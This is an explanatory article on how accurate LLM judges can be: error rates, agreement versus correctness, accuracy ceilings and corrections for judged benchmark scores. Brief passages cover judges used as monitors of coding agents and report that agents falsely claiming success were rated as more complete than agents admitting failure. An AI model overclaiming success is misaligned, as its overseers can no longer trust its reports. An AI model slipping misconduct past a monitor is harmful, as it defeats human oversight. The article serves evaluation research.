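# Accuracy ceilings on LLM judges and the problem of persuasive but incorrect verdicts

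## What an LLM judge is and how its errors are counted

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) used to decide whether an output is correct, or which of two outputs is better. The output may be an answer to a maths problem, a proof, a summary, code or the full log of a software agent's work. Developers use LLM judges because many such outputs have no single right wording that a program could match, and because human graders are slow and expensive. The judge reads the output together with whatever the developer supplies, such as the question, a marking scheme or a model solution, and returns a verdict. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes this as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the output, C the supplied material and ŷ the verdict.

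The verdict is the judge's decision alone, such as "accept", "reject", "four out of five" or "answer B". Judges often also give an explanation, which *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) treats as a separate output. The distinction matters because a reader can find the explanation convincing even when the verdict is wrong.

The practice is usually called LLM-as-a-judge, a name that goes back to 2023. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic study of it in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wrote 80 two-turn questions (MT-Bench), collected answers from six models, and had both GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, choose between pairs of answers. With ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. The figures were 66% and 63% when ties were included and any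 verdict that changed when the answers swapped places was counted as a tie.

Those numbers concern which answer people prefer. On ten maths questions, each run in both answer orders, GPT-4 judged a wrong answer to be correct in 14 of 20 trials. When the researchers had GPT-4 solve each problem separately and then gave it that solution as a reference, the failures fell to 3 of 20. GPT-4 is long obsolete, but the gap between matching people's preferences and telling right from wrong already existed in early LLM judges.

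### Three forms of verdict

In the simplest form, an LLM judge reads one output and accepts or rejects it. It can instead score the output, for example from 1 to 5, and the developer may choose a cutoff to turn the score into acceptance or rejection. A judge can also compare two answers and pick the better one. Some systems also use a judge to rank a whole list.

These forms can give conflicting verdicts. Li and colleagues point out that a judge can give answer A a 5 and answer B a 4, yet not prefer A when it sees them side by side. Choices between two answers also depend on their order. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that this bias was smaller in stronger judges, but one of them, MiniMax-M2.7, still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. If one answer in each pair is better, each changed verdict was wrong in one of the two orders,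 so at least 7% of the verdicts across both orders were wrong.

### Where the verdicts go

Benchmarks are the most visible use of LLM judges. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published the guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in 2026. It describes automatic grading, often by an LLM, as increasingly central to how organisations compare AI systems, and tells evaluators to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

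Verdicts also serve as training rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that, for tasks no simple program can check, it dropped the usual separate reward model, which outputs only a number. Instead, the model under training grades the outputs itself using written rubrics. *DR Tulu* (2025), a model that writes research reports with search tools, is rewarded by a judge that scores each rubric item 0, 0.5 or 1.

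A third use is filtering training data. *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes this as common for machine-written examples. In *FineInstructions* (2026), a small judge model grades question-and-answer pairs from 1 to 5, and the pipeline keeps those that score 4 or more. In *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), the judge kept 2,871 of 4,413 records of agents at work.

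Companies also use judges to watch AI systems in operation. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, describes a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking that reads completed sessions of OpenAI's internal coding agents and sends suspicious sessions to people.

When a judge accepts a bad output, the damage depends on how the judge is used. On a benchmark, the mistake raises the model's score. In training, it rewards the bad output, so the model produces more like it. In data filtering, the bad output enters the next model's training data, and in monitoring, an agent's misconduct goes unseen.

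### Counting the errors

Ground truth is the correct label that a verdict is scored against, such as "valid" or "invalid" for a proof. It may come from a known answer, from tests that run the code, or from experts who agree on the label. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match ground truth. It combines two abilities that can differ greatly, so it helps to measure them separately. The true-positive rate is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and the true-negative rate is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects.

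In an invented example, a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are correct. The judge accepts 95% of the correct answers and rejects 40% of the wrong ones.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Wrong answers | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| All answers | 915 | 85 | 1,000 |

The judge is right on 855 + 40 = 895 answers, an accuracy of 89.5%. A judge that accepts every answer without reading it is right on 900, or 90%, so it has higher accuracy even though it catches no errors. The first judge catches 40 wrong answers but rejects 45 correct ones, and accuracy gives each the same weight. It also accepts 60 of the 100 wrong answers, which can't be inferred from its accuracy alone.

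The arithmetic behind this is short. Write p for the share of answers that are correct. Then

accuracy = p × (true-positive rate) + (1 − p) × (true-negative rate).

With p = 0.9, the true-positive rate has nine times the weight of the true-negative rate. If the judge lost all its ability to spot errors, its accuracy would drop by only four points, to 85.5%. Accuracy also depends on the share of correct answers, even when the judge's two rates stay the same. The judge's original rates, 95% and 40%, would give an accuracy of 67.5% if half of the answers were correct, and 45.5% on a hard problem set with only 10% correct answers.

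Which errors matter most depends on how the judge is used. As a data filter, it reduces the share of wrong answers from 10% to 6.6% (60 of the 915 answers it accepts), which helps somewhat but leaves the dataset far from clean. As a benchmark grader, it gives the model a score of 91.5% when the true score is 90%. The two scores are close only because the 60 false acceptances and 45 false rejections nearly cancel. Correcting such a score, as in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), requires estimates of both error rates.

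One remedy is to average the two rates, which gives balanced accuracy. The invented judge scores 67.5%, and the one that accepts everything scores 50%. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends this figure for choosing between judges and gives an example in which 83 of 1,000 labelled responses broke the rules. One judge missed 20 of the violations and raised 133 false alarms, while the other missed 36 and raised 69. The second judge has the higher accuracy (90% to 85%), but the first has the higher balanced accuracy (81% to 75%). Balanced accuracy assumes that the two rates matter equally, and a company that pays people to review every alarm might reasonably choose the second judge. Reporting both rates lets readers decide how to weigh them.

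Some safety papers label the bad outcome "positive", which can confuse readers. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of LLM monitors, defines the miss rate as the share of misbehaviour that the monitor lets through. If accepting means letting a case through, the miss rate is one minus the true-negative rate as defined above, and the false alarm rate is one minus the true-positive rate.

The invented judge's errors are fairly mild compared with those of some real judges. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge feedback that other models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Measured against human labels, most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so overall accuracy stayed high and hid how much invalid feedback the judges accepted. A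 judge with exactly those two rates would be right about 91% of the time, while one that accepted everything would be right 92.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of the invalid feedback (53.5%) but accepted the smallest share of the valid feedback (83.8%).

Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and the study covers one task, so the exact rates probably do not carry over to current judges. The lean towards acceptance does turn up elsewhere:

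- In *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged compliant answers, in every configuration. ChatGPT was the exception. These are counts and not rates, so they depend partly on how many violations the test set held.
- In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four judges graded 50 medical answers that a clinician had also graded. GPT-5.5 was too lenient in 16 cases and too strict in one. The clinician in question was the stricter one, which makes any judge look more lenient, though hardly by 16 to 1.

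### Agreement and correctness

Agreement is the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. Anyone can compute it without knowing the right answers, which explains much of its popularity. If a second copy of the invented judge makes exactly the same errors, the two agree on all 1,000 answers, yet 60 wrong ones still pass. Agreement with other models, agreement with people and correctness are therefore three different measurements, and a judge can do well on one and badly on another.

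LLM judges agreed with each other more than with people as early as 2023. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between the answers of two anonymous models. Excluding ties, the models agreed with each other 94 to 96% of the time and with people 83 to 87% of the time. Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) found a wider gap with recent models in *Agreement Is Not Validity*. They asked GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 why a student had gone wrong in each of 100 excerpts from maths tutoring. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The models reached 0.755 to 0.781 with one another, but only 0.524 to 0.597 with a reference that two human raters had settled by discussion.

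The two raters' agreement was only 0.588 before they talked, so some of the gap between the models and the reference comes from the difficulty of the labels. But difficulty alone would not make the models agree so much more with each other. They tended to make the same error, diagnosing a conceptual gap where the reference gave another label. Such shared errors, called correlated errors, also make a panel of judges less useful.

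*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. When rating how comprehensive an analysis was, three LLM judges agreed with each other far more than three human annotators did (0.41 against 0.09 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa). Yet each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the human average, at 0.16 to 0.33. Because the human ratings were so inconsistent, even an excellent judge might have correlated weakly with their average.

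A judge's agreement with people also depends on which people are doing the rating. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, took 1,600 summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated separately, and compared one judge's scores with each group's ratings. The average correlation was 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with those of the rest of their group, so they were not answering at random. They were measuring something different from the experts, whose ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge's scores did. This is one dataset and one family of judge models, but it shows that a figure for human agreement means little unless we know who the raters were.

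Researchers still treat agreement between judges as a sign of correctness. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks for magistrates, four judges ranked the competing models almost identically, which the paper says suggests that they were responding to genuine differences in quality. That may be true, but a preference shared by all four would also produce near-identical rankings. *From Procedures to Permissions* relies on a similar check for its filter, whose judge, GLM-5.2, agreed with GPT-6 Sol on 91 of 100 sampled records. This is fair evidence that swapping one judge for the other would change little, but it doesn't show how many of the 2,871 records that passed the filter are faulty.

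Comparison with careful human labels is better evidence, and some judges do well on it. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a judge matched labels combined from five experts on 92% of 892 validity checks, with a kappa of 0.82, about the same as the agreement among the experts. But the remaining errors can all be in the same direction. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) examines statistical tests run on uncorrected judge scores. For most agreement measures on rating scales, the risk of finding a nonexistent difference between two systems was still high at an agreement of 0.90, and became normal only above 0.99.

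The 60 wrong answers that the invented judge let through raise the questions of how accurate judges can be, alone or together, and how a wrong answer, or a wrong verdict on it, comes to look right. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) gives an example of the second from the logs of AI agents. LLM judges rated runs in which the agent claimed success as more complete than runs in which it admitted failure, whatever the actual outcome. When each method could flag 10% of the runs for human review, the strongest judge found 13% of the false successes, and a simple classifier using word statistics found 72%. The classifier had the advantage of training on labelled runs, but it could not have done so well unless the logs contained signs of the failure.

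## What limits the accuracy of a single judge

An accuracy ceiling is the highest accuracy that a judge or panel can reach, however a developer prompts it or combines its verdicts. Each ceiling applies to a particular set of items, their ground-truth labels, the material the judge sees, and the judge model or models. A ceiling is harder to establish than a score. A judge that scores 70% has a ceiling of at least 70%, but it might score higher with a better prompt. Showing that 70% is the ceiling requires either an argument that covers every possible prompt or a long record of failed attempts to do better.

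For some ceilings there is such an argument. Write z for everything the judge sees, meaning the output plus any supplied material. Among all the cases that look exactly like z, let p(z) be the share in which the output is correct. The judge cannot tell these cases apart, so its best policy is to accept all of them if p(z) is above one half and reject all of them otherwise. Averaging over all cases gives

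ceiling = E[max(p(z), 1 − p(z))],

where E stands for the average. Suppose an assistant replies "the documents do not give a price" 100 times, the reply is true 70 times, and the judge sees the reply but not the documents. If nothing else distinguishes the cases, no judge can expect to be right on more than 70 of them.

A ceiling below 100% can have three sources:

- The question has no settled answer. Qualified people would label the same output differently even with everything in front of them, so p(z) stays away from 0 and 1 whatever z contains.
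- The judge does not see the evidence it needs. The correct label depends on something outside z, and adding it moves p(z) towards 0 or 1, which raises the ceiling.
- The judge lacks the competence to decide. Here z does settle the label, so the formula gives 100%, but the model cannot work out which label is right. This ceiling belongs to one model with a given budget for reasoning, and another model may do better.

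Unsettled questions and missing evidence limit every judge that sees the same material, people included. Real scores usually mix all three.

### Questions without a settled answer

Experts can disagree even about questions written to have one right answer. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) collected three expert labels ("correct", "incorrect" or "not sure") for each of 1,200 model responses, most of them to finance questions. The three labels were unanimous for 54% of the responses. Another 14% had no majority for either verdict, and the researchers dropped them. A judge that must say "correct" or "incorrect" could match a randomly chosen one of these labels at most about 80% of the time (0.54 + 0.32 × 2/3 + 0.14 × 1/3). Each question had a worked answer, so much of the disagreement probably came from slips rather than open questions. In that case, a judge could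 be correct more than 80% of the time, even though it couldn't agree with these labels that often.

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested 60 judge designs, which combined ten models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. Each design marked 600 answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Average accuracy was 96.5% overall but 64.4% on 47 items that the researchers call ambiguous, which made up 8% of the set and produced 79% of all the errors. Neither a longer prompt nor more reasoning helped much on these items. Accuracy ranged from 61.8% with the shortest prompt to 66.3% with the longest, and it was 64.2% at the default reasoning effort and 64.5% at the low setting.

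Every question had a verified answer that every judge saw, so the 64% accuracy on ambiguous items does not establish a ceiling for questions without an answer. An item counted as ambiguous if fewer than 90% of the designs agreed on it, and the researchers then settled its label by hand. The judges only had to decide whether the response matched the verified answer, so presumably much of the disagreement was about whether to count a differently worded or partly right response. The definition of ambiguous also partly explains the low figure, because average accuracy cannot reach 90% on an item where fewer than 90% of designs agree. Accuracy on these items varied widely by model. gpt-oss 120b was right 81.4% of the time and Gemini 3.7 Flash 33.7%, and nearly all of Gemini's errors were accepting incorrect responses.

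The 96.5% should also be read with caution, because the label for each of the other 553 items was whatever at least 90% of the designs had said. A mistake that nearly all of them shared would count as a correct verdict. The study does show that, with the model fixed, prompts and reasoning effort barely changed how many errors the judges made in this matching task. Prompts did change the kind of error. Wrong acceptances made up 81% of the errors with the shortest prompt and 52% with the longest.

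The same paper's rating tasks provide somewhat cleaner evidence about unsettled questions. People rated sentences from 1 to 7 for sentiment and for toxicity, and they agreed less about toxicity (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68, compared with 0.86 for sentiment). The judges were also further from the average human rating on toxicity. Their typical error per sentence was above half a point in 83% of the toxicity designs and 3% of the sentiment designs.

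### Evidence the judge never sees

A user asks an assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieves three passages and replies that they do not answer the question, although one of them gives a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs, but flagged the error when it also saw the passages.

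In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) ran judges with and without the source material that an output was supposed to respect, keeping the rest of the prompt the same. Their clearest result comes from 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Without the document, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had balanced accuracies between 0.565 and 0.587, where 0.5 is chance. With it, they scored between 0.775 and 0.795. Although the most expensive of the three costs 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, the worst judge with the document beat the best judge without it by 19 points.

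Much of the gain came from fewer false alarms, with the share of supported claims that the judge wrongly flagged falling from 43% to 15%. On news summaries, the judge flagged 80% of the correct sentences without the article and 31% with it, while the share of errors it caught fell slightly. The paper also reports that, in another dataset, a judge found 514 of 562 errors with the source, 40% more than the 366 it found without it. That figure depends on a lenient method, in which a small model decided whether each complaint pointed to a known error. Under a stricter method based on quoted text, the judge caught 95% of the errors without the source and 92% with it.

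The argument from p(z) explains why a stronger judge did not close the gap. Kumar and colleagues make a similar argument using the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. They also point out that three similar scores show a plateau over a narrow range of judges but do not prove a bound. A model may have learned in training what a missing document would have said, but this knowledge can mislead it. When judging short answers without the supporting text, the judge wrongly flagged 54% of the correct ones when given the question and 20% when given only the answer. The question probably led the judge to form its own answer and mark down anything that differed, but the two prompts also differed in wording, so the cause is uncertain.

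Given only the three source sentences nearest each claim, 11% of the text, the judge still found 98% of the errors it had found with the whole source. False alarms rose slightly, from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. The relevance of the source mattered far more than its length. With no source, the judge raised 12.4 false alarms per error-free answer, and giving it the source for a different question increased that to 20.9. On summaries of long documents, even the right source raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. The judge had the evidence in that case, so its remaining errors were probably due to limited competence.

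Missing evidence does more damage when a system acts on the verdicts. In one experiment, two models revised their answers to follow a judge's complaints, and a program measured the share of the user's formatting and content rules that the answers satisfied. When the judge saw only the answers, the share fell from 84% to 70%. Telling the models to revise without giving them any complaints raised it to 87%. In a less extreme follow-up, the judge saw the request without the rules, and the share still fell by 8 points.

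### Is checking easier than solving?

A model's limited competence would matter less if it could judge answers that it could not have produced. Many people expect this, because it is true of familiar puzzles. Filling in a hard sudoku takes a long search, while checking a completed grid takes one pass over the rows, columns and boxes. Applied to LLM judges, the argument has three premises:

1. The answer contains what the solver had to search for, so the judge can skip the search.
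2. There is a way of checking the answer that demands less skill than finding it.
3. The judge actually carries out that check and does not go by how the answer looks.

If all three hold, a judge's ceiling lies above its own ability to solve problems.

A judge can check a completed sudoku from the grid alone, but it can't check a bare final answer that way. If a response gives only "0.5 bits" as the capacity of a communication channel, the judge has to derive the capacity itself. Reading the response is also not enough when the fault is an omission, such as a medical answer that leaves out a dangerous drug interaction, because nothing in the text indicates what is missing.

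The second premise is much stronger for rejecting than for accepting. One error is enough to reject an answer, whereas accepting it means ruling out errors everywhere. A programmer can write a standard, correct solution without ever thinking of the rare input on which somebody else's program crashes. Whoever judges the other program has to think of it. (Formal proofs, in which a computer can check every step, are the great exception.)

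Whether judges satisfy the third premise is an empirical matter. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) tested the conclusion directly in *JudgeBench*. They had GPT-4o answer hard questions with known answers, kept the questions it got right only some of the time, and built 350 pairs of one correct and one incorrect response. They then compared how often four models picked the correct response with how often the same models solved the problems themselves.

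| Model | Maths: solved / judged | Coding: solved / judged | All: solved / judged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 58.9% / 75.0% | 73.8% / 59.5% | 54.6% / 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.7% / 66.1% | 88.1% / 64.3% | 64.6% / 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63.3% / 69.6% | 66.7% / 50.0% | 57.7% / 56.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.5% / 64.3% | 64.3% / 26.2% | 40.3% / 47.1% |

Overall, judging was about as hard as solving. It was easier in maths and harder in coding, which fits the point about rare inputs, though there were only 56 maths pairs and 42 coding pairs. The comparison is imperfect because a judge choosing between two responses gets some right by luck, although it also had to pick the correct one consistently when their order was swapped. Tan and colleagues treat 50% as random guessing, but a judge that flipped a coin each time would be right in both orders for only a quarter of the pairs.

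The same benchmark, however, offers some evidence that training can improve a model's checking without making it larger. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B and trained to score answers picked the correct response in 62% of the pairs, compared with 41% for Llama 3.1 8B itself as an ordinary judge. Some of that gap comes from the scoring method, since a reward model rates each response separately and its verdict cannot change with the order of the responses.

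### Judges that cannot answer the question

Krumdick and colleagues looked at the link between solving and judging question by question. Their data combined 160 questions written by finance professionals with 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Five models judged pairs of one correct and one incorrect response, and the researchers recorded whether each judge had answered the question correctly itself. The figures for GPT-4o, the strongest of the five on the finance questions, are Cohen's kappa with the experts' labels:

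| Reference answer shown to GPT-4o | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had answered wrongly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| An expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

With an expert's answer to compare against (last row), GPT-4o judged responses to the questions it got wrong almost as well as responses to the others. It had lacked the right answer. Those questions were presumably harder, but this result counts against the idea that responses to them are harder for any judge to assess. Giving GPT-4o its own wrong answer made its judgments worse, which is a reason to doubt the common practice of having a judge solve the problem first.

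A model can answer a question correctly and still judge responses to it poorly. When GPT-4o had to accept or reject one response at a time without a reference, its kappa was only 0.46 on questions it had answered correctly.

A reference answer helps a judge only if it is correct. The researchers found that 15 of the 40 reference answers GPT-4 wrote for the MT-Bench questions were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges had a combined kappa of 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a subtly wrong one. With GPT-4o answers that experts had confirmed as correct, kappa was 0.61, nearly as high as the 0.69 with human-written references, so a developer can have experts check references instead of writing them, which is probably cheaper.

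Even a correct reference can lower a judge's accuracy when many answers are acceptable. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge of news summaries a correct human summary along with the article, its balanced accuracy fell from 0.769 to 0.618. The judge apparently treated sentences as errors when the human summary did not include them. On questions with a single right answer, replacing the source text with a reference raised balanced accuracy from 0.852 to 0.919. Part of that gain arises simply because a correct answer to such a question repeats the reference.

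### How far better models help

The ceilings that come from a judge's limited competence largely reflect older models and should disappear as models improve. On *JudgeBench*, GPT-4o scored 56.6%, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 70.6% at low effort and 80.9% at high effort. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that reasoning effort made no difference, but their judges only had to compare against a verified answer, whereas a JudgeBench judge has to work out which response is right.

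Newer models still differ widely on harder tests. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) tested models on Hard2Verify, a benchmark for finding faulty steps in written reasoning, using a score out of 100 that reflects both missed faults and false alarms. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 73.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 69.5. Opus 4.6 was usually right when it reported a fault, but it found only 62.5% of the faults. Later models have overtaken all three, so these scores are minimum figures for what a judge can do now.

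A newer model can also be a worse judge than its predecessor. In *RankJudge* (2026), a benchmark for judging multi-turn conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 did worse than Opus 4.6, and four revised prompts failed to close the gap. The paper suggests "a capability ceiling rather than a prompting deficiency", though it also observes that Opus 4.7 deliberated too little before reaching its verdicts. That seems more like a failure of the prompts to bring out the model's ability than a lack of ability, and four is a small number of prompts to have tried.

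As judges become more competent, the answers they judge improve too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the correct response in 64.3% of the pairs that GPT-4o had written but in only 44.8% of the pairs it had written itself. When a new model both writes and judges the answers, the remaining errors tend to be ones it has trouble detecting. A judge's accuracy on last year's answers may therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy on this year's.

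Missing evidence is different because making a judge more capable doesn't add documents to its prompt. A better model may know more public facts, and with search tools it can fetch some of what it lacks, which changes z and so raises the ceiling. But it can't infer a company's private policy, or what a tool returned during an agent's run, if the answer it is judging is consistent with several possibilities. The remedy is to show the judge the missing material. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, a cheap judge with the material outperformed an expensive one without it.

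Better models will settle some questions that seemed open only because they were difficult. Where experts apply different standards, a more capable model does not help, and someone has to choose the standard. Asking a more definite question can be enough to do this. When Kumar and colleagues asked a judge whether a response satisfied every rule in the instruction, instead of whether it was good, the share of satisfied rules that it wrongly reported as broken fell from 55% to 41%. A stricter question can raise measured accuracy while leaving out part of what the developer cared about, so the gain is real only if the new question is still the one the developer needed answered.

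## What an imperfect judge can show about a model's score

Readers of a benchmark usually see only a model's overall score, not individual verdicts. The score is typically the share of the model's answers that the judge accepted, and the judge's errors distort it in a predictable way.

Write θ for the model's true score (the share of its answers that are correct), q1 for the judge's true-positive rate and q0 for its true-negative rate. The judge accepts a share q1 of the correct answers and a share 1 − q0 of the wrong ones, so

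judged score = θq1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0).

For the judge in the earlier invented example, q1 = 0.95 and q0 = 0.40, and the formula becomes 0.60 + 0.35θ.

| True score | Judged score |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 60% |
| 60% | 81% |
| 90% | 91.5% |
| 100% | 95% |

A model with a true score of 60% gains 21 points, while one at 90% gains only 1.5, so the 30-point gap between them shrinks to 10.5. The factor 0.35 is q1 + q0 − 1, known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. This judge overstates true scores below 92.3%, where false acceptances and false rejections cancel, and understates those above it.

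Solving the formula for θ gives the correction:

θ = (judged score + q0 − 1) / (q1 + q0 − 1).

The correction turns a judged score of 0.81 into (0.81 − 0.60)/0.35 = 0.60, which is the model's true accuracy. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies it to LLM judges.

If q1 and q0 are the same for every model and J is above zero, a better model always has a higher expected judged score. Ranking models by expected score then gives the correct order, even though the scores are inaccurate. But q1 and q0 can vary depending on which model the judge is scoring.

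### How a better model can score lower

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that a judge can completely reverse the ranking of models better than itself. In the proof, the judge marks two-option questions by comparing each answer with its own, and every evaluated model correctly answers all the questions the judge gets right, plus some others.

Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes/no questions correctly and marks a model's answer correct when it matches the judge's own. Model A is right on those 80 questions and 5 others, so its true score is 85%. Model B is right on those 80 and 15 others, so its true score is 95%. Each model's errors fall on questions the judge also gets wrong, and with only two options they give the same wrong answer, which the judge marks correct. The judge therefore gives model A 95% (80 plus its 15 errors) and model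 B 85% (80 plus its 5 errors), ranking the less accurate model higher because it shares more of the judge's mistakes.

Questions with more options allow different wrong answers, so the reversal need not be complete. Dorner and colleagues had Llama 3 70B grade the ten best models on a public leaderboard for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Grading by Llama's own answers, which were 79% accurate, scrambled the ranking badly but did not fully reverse it. A judge that reads a model's reasoning might do better than one that only compares answers. Still, GPT-4o judged less accurately when it was shown its own wrong answer, so a judge that relies on its own answers is plausible.

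A judge that agrees closely with the ground truth can still distort a model's score. If it agrees on a share r of the model's answers, its errors on the remaining 1 − r could all be false acceptances, which would raise the score by 1 − r, or all false rejections, which would lower it by the same amount. At 90% agreement, one model's score could be 10 points too high and another's 10 points too low, so only a true gap of more than 20 points guarantees the right order. Leading models often differ by a point or two, so guaranteeing their order would require agreement above 99% on every model. This is the worst case, and in practice some of the errors cancel.

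A judge can give a model the correct score without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If a model is right 95% of the time and a judge accepts a random 95% of its answers, then on average the judged score will be correct and so will 90.5% of the verdicts (0.95² + 0.05²).

### How many human labels a judge can save

Correcting a score requires a calibration set of answers that have both a verdict from the judge and a trusted label, usually from a person. Dividing by J magnifies any error in the rates estimated from that set. If a developer estimates q0 as 0.50 when it is really 0.40, the correction turns a judged score of 0.81 into 0.69 instead of 0.60.

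With a weak judge, the corrected score can be less precise than a score based on human labels alone. Suppose the developer has 200 human labels, split evenly between correct and wrong answers. The variance formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±13 points around the corrected score of 60%, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. If the developer instead ignored the judge and had people label 200 random answers from the model, the interval would be about ±7 points.

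The same paper works out when the correction beats human labels alone. If q1 and q0 are equal, both must exceed about 85%, and even that is enough only when the model being scored is right about half the time. None of the seven judges tested on votes from Chatbot Arena met the condition, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, which is easier to judge, even GPT-4.1-mini met it.

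Prediction-powered inference, a general statistical method from 2023, uses human labels to correct the judged score without estimating q1 or q0. It takes the model's judged score on a large set of answers and adds the average difference between human labels and verdicts on a small random sample of the same model's answers. If the judge accepts 81% of 10,000 answers, and on the labelled sample it accepts 80% while people accept 61%, the estimate is 81 − 19 = 62%. A refined version, PPI++, gives the verdicts less weight when they are less informative. With the best weight, the estimate's variance is never higher than it would be using the human labels alone.

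How much it helps depends on ρ, the correlation between judged and true scores across the model's answers. With n human labels and unlimited verdicts, the variance of the estimate is

θ(1 − θ)(1 − ρ²) / n,

compared with θ(1 − θ)/n for the labels alone. Each label therefore does the work of at most 1/(1 − ρ²) labels. Dorner and colleagues proved that no unbiased method can beat this limit if all it uses is the labels and verdicts themselves. For the invented judge and a model with a true score of 90%, ρ² is 0.14 and the limit is 1.17. In other words, an unlimited supply of verdicts makes 100 human labels worth 117.

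The main result is that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with the ground truth at least half the time, but no more often than the model answers correctly. The judge can then at best halve the number of human labels needed.

To see where the limit comes from, suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and a judge agrees with the ground truth on 90 of the answers. In the best case, all ten of the judge's errors are false rejections. It then rejects 20 answers, ten wrong and ten correct, so a rejected answer is as likely to be right as wrong. Here ρ² is 0.44, so 100 ground-truth labels combined with the judge's verdicts give an estimate about as precise as 180 labels alone.

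The proof covers right-or-wrong scores on randomly sampled items. Dorner and colleagues also tried two ways around it:

- The judge can give a probability instead of a yes or no. The factor of two still holds for prediction-powered inference under a similar condition. When Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet on MMLU this way, the saving rose but stayed below two.
- The evaluator can sample separately from different groups of questions. This could in principle exceed the limit, but for leading models it rarely saved more than a factor of two over the same sampling without a judge.

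Measured savings were often smaller than the theory permits. On MMLU, with GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B as judges, the best possible saving exceeded a factor of two only when the strongest judges evaluated Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4's preferences replaced those of experts, the best possible saving came close to two for some of the six models but never exceeded it. These models are obsolete, but the problem recurs with each generation because the newest model is often better than any available judge.

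The exception is a task where judging is much easier than answering. Dorner and colleagues show that if a judge's error rate is ε times the model's, the limit could rise from 2 to 2/ε. Checking a response against a verified answer is a good candidate, since the judges in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study were right on 96.5% of such items. If their errors were equally common on right and wrong answers, and the model was right half the time, one label used with the judge could replace about seven used alone. A specialised judge with plenty of training data might also exceed the limit of 2.

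### Calibrating on earlier models

Jain and colleagues used their labelled feedback on student programs to develop a method that lets a developer with human labels for older models evaluate new ones without collecting more. A judge with a true-positive rate of 96% and a true-negative rate of 25%, close to what they found for most models, has a J (the sum of the two rates minus 1) of only 0.21. Across the six models whose feedback people had labelled, the share of valid feedback ranged from 86.5% to 95.4%, but such a judge would show a range of only 93.2% to 95.0%.

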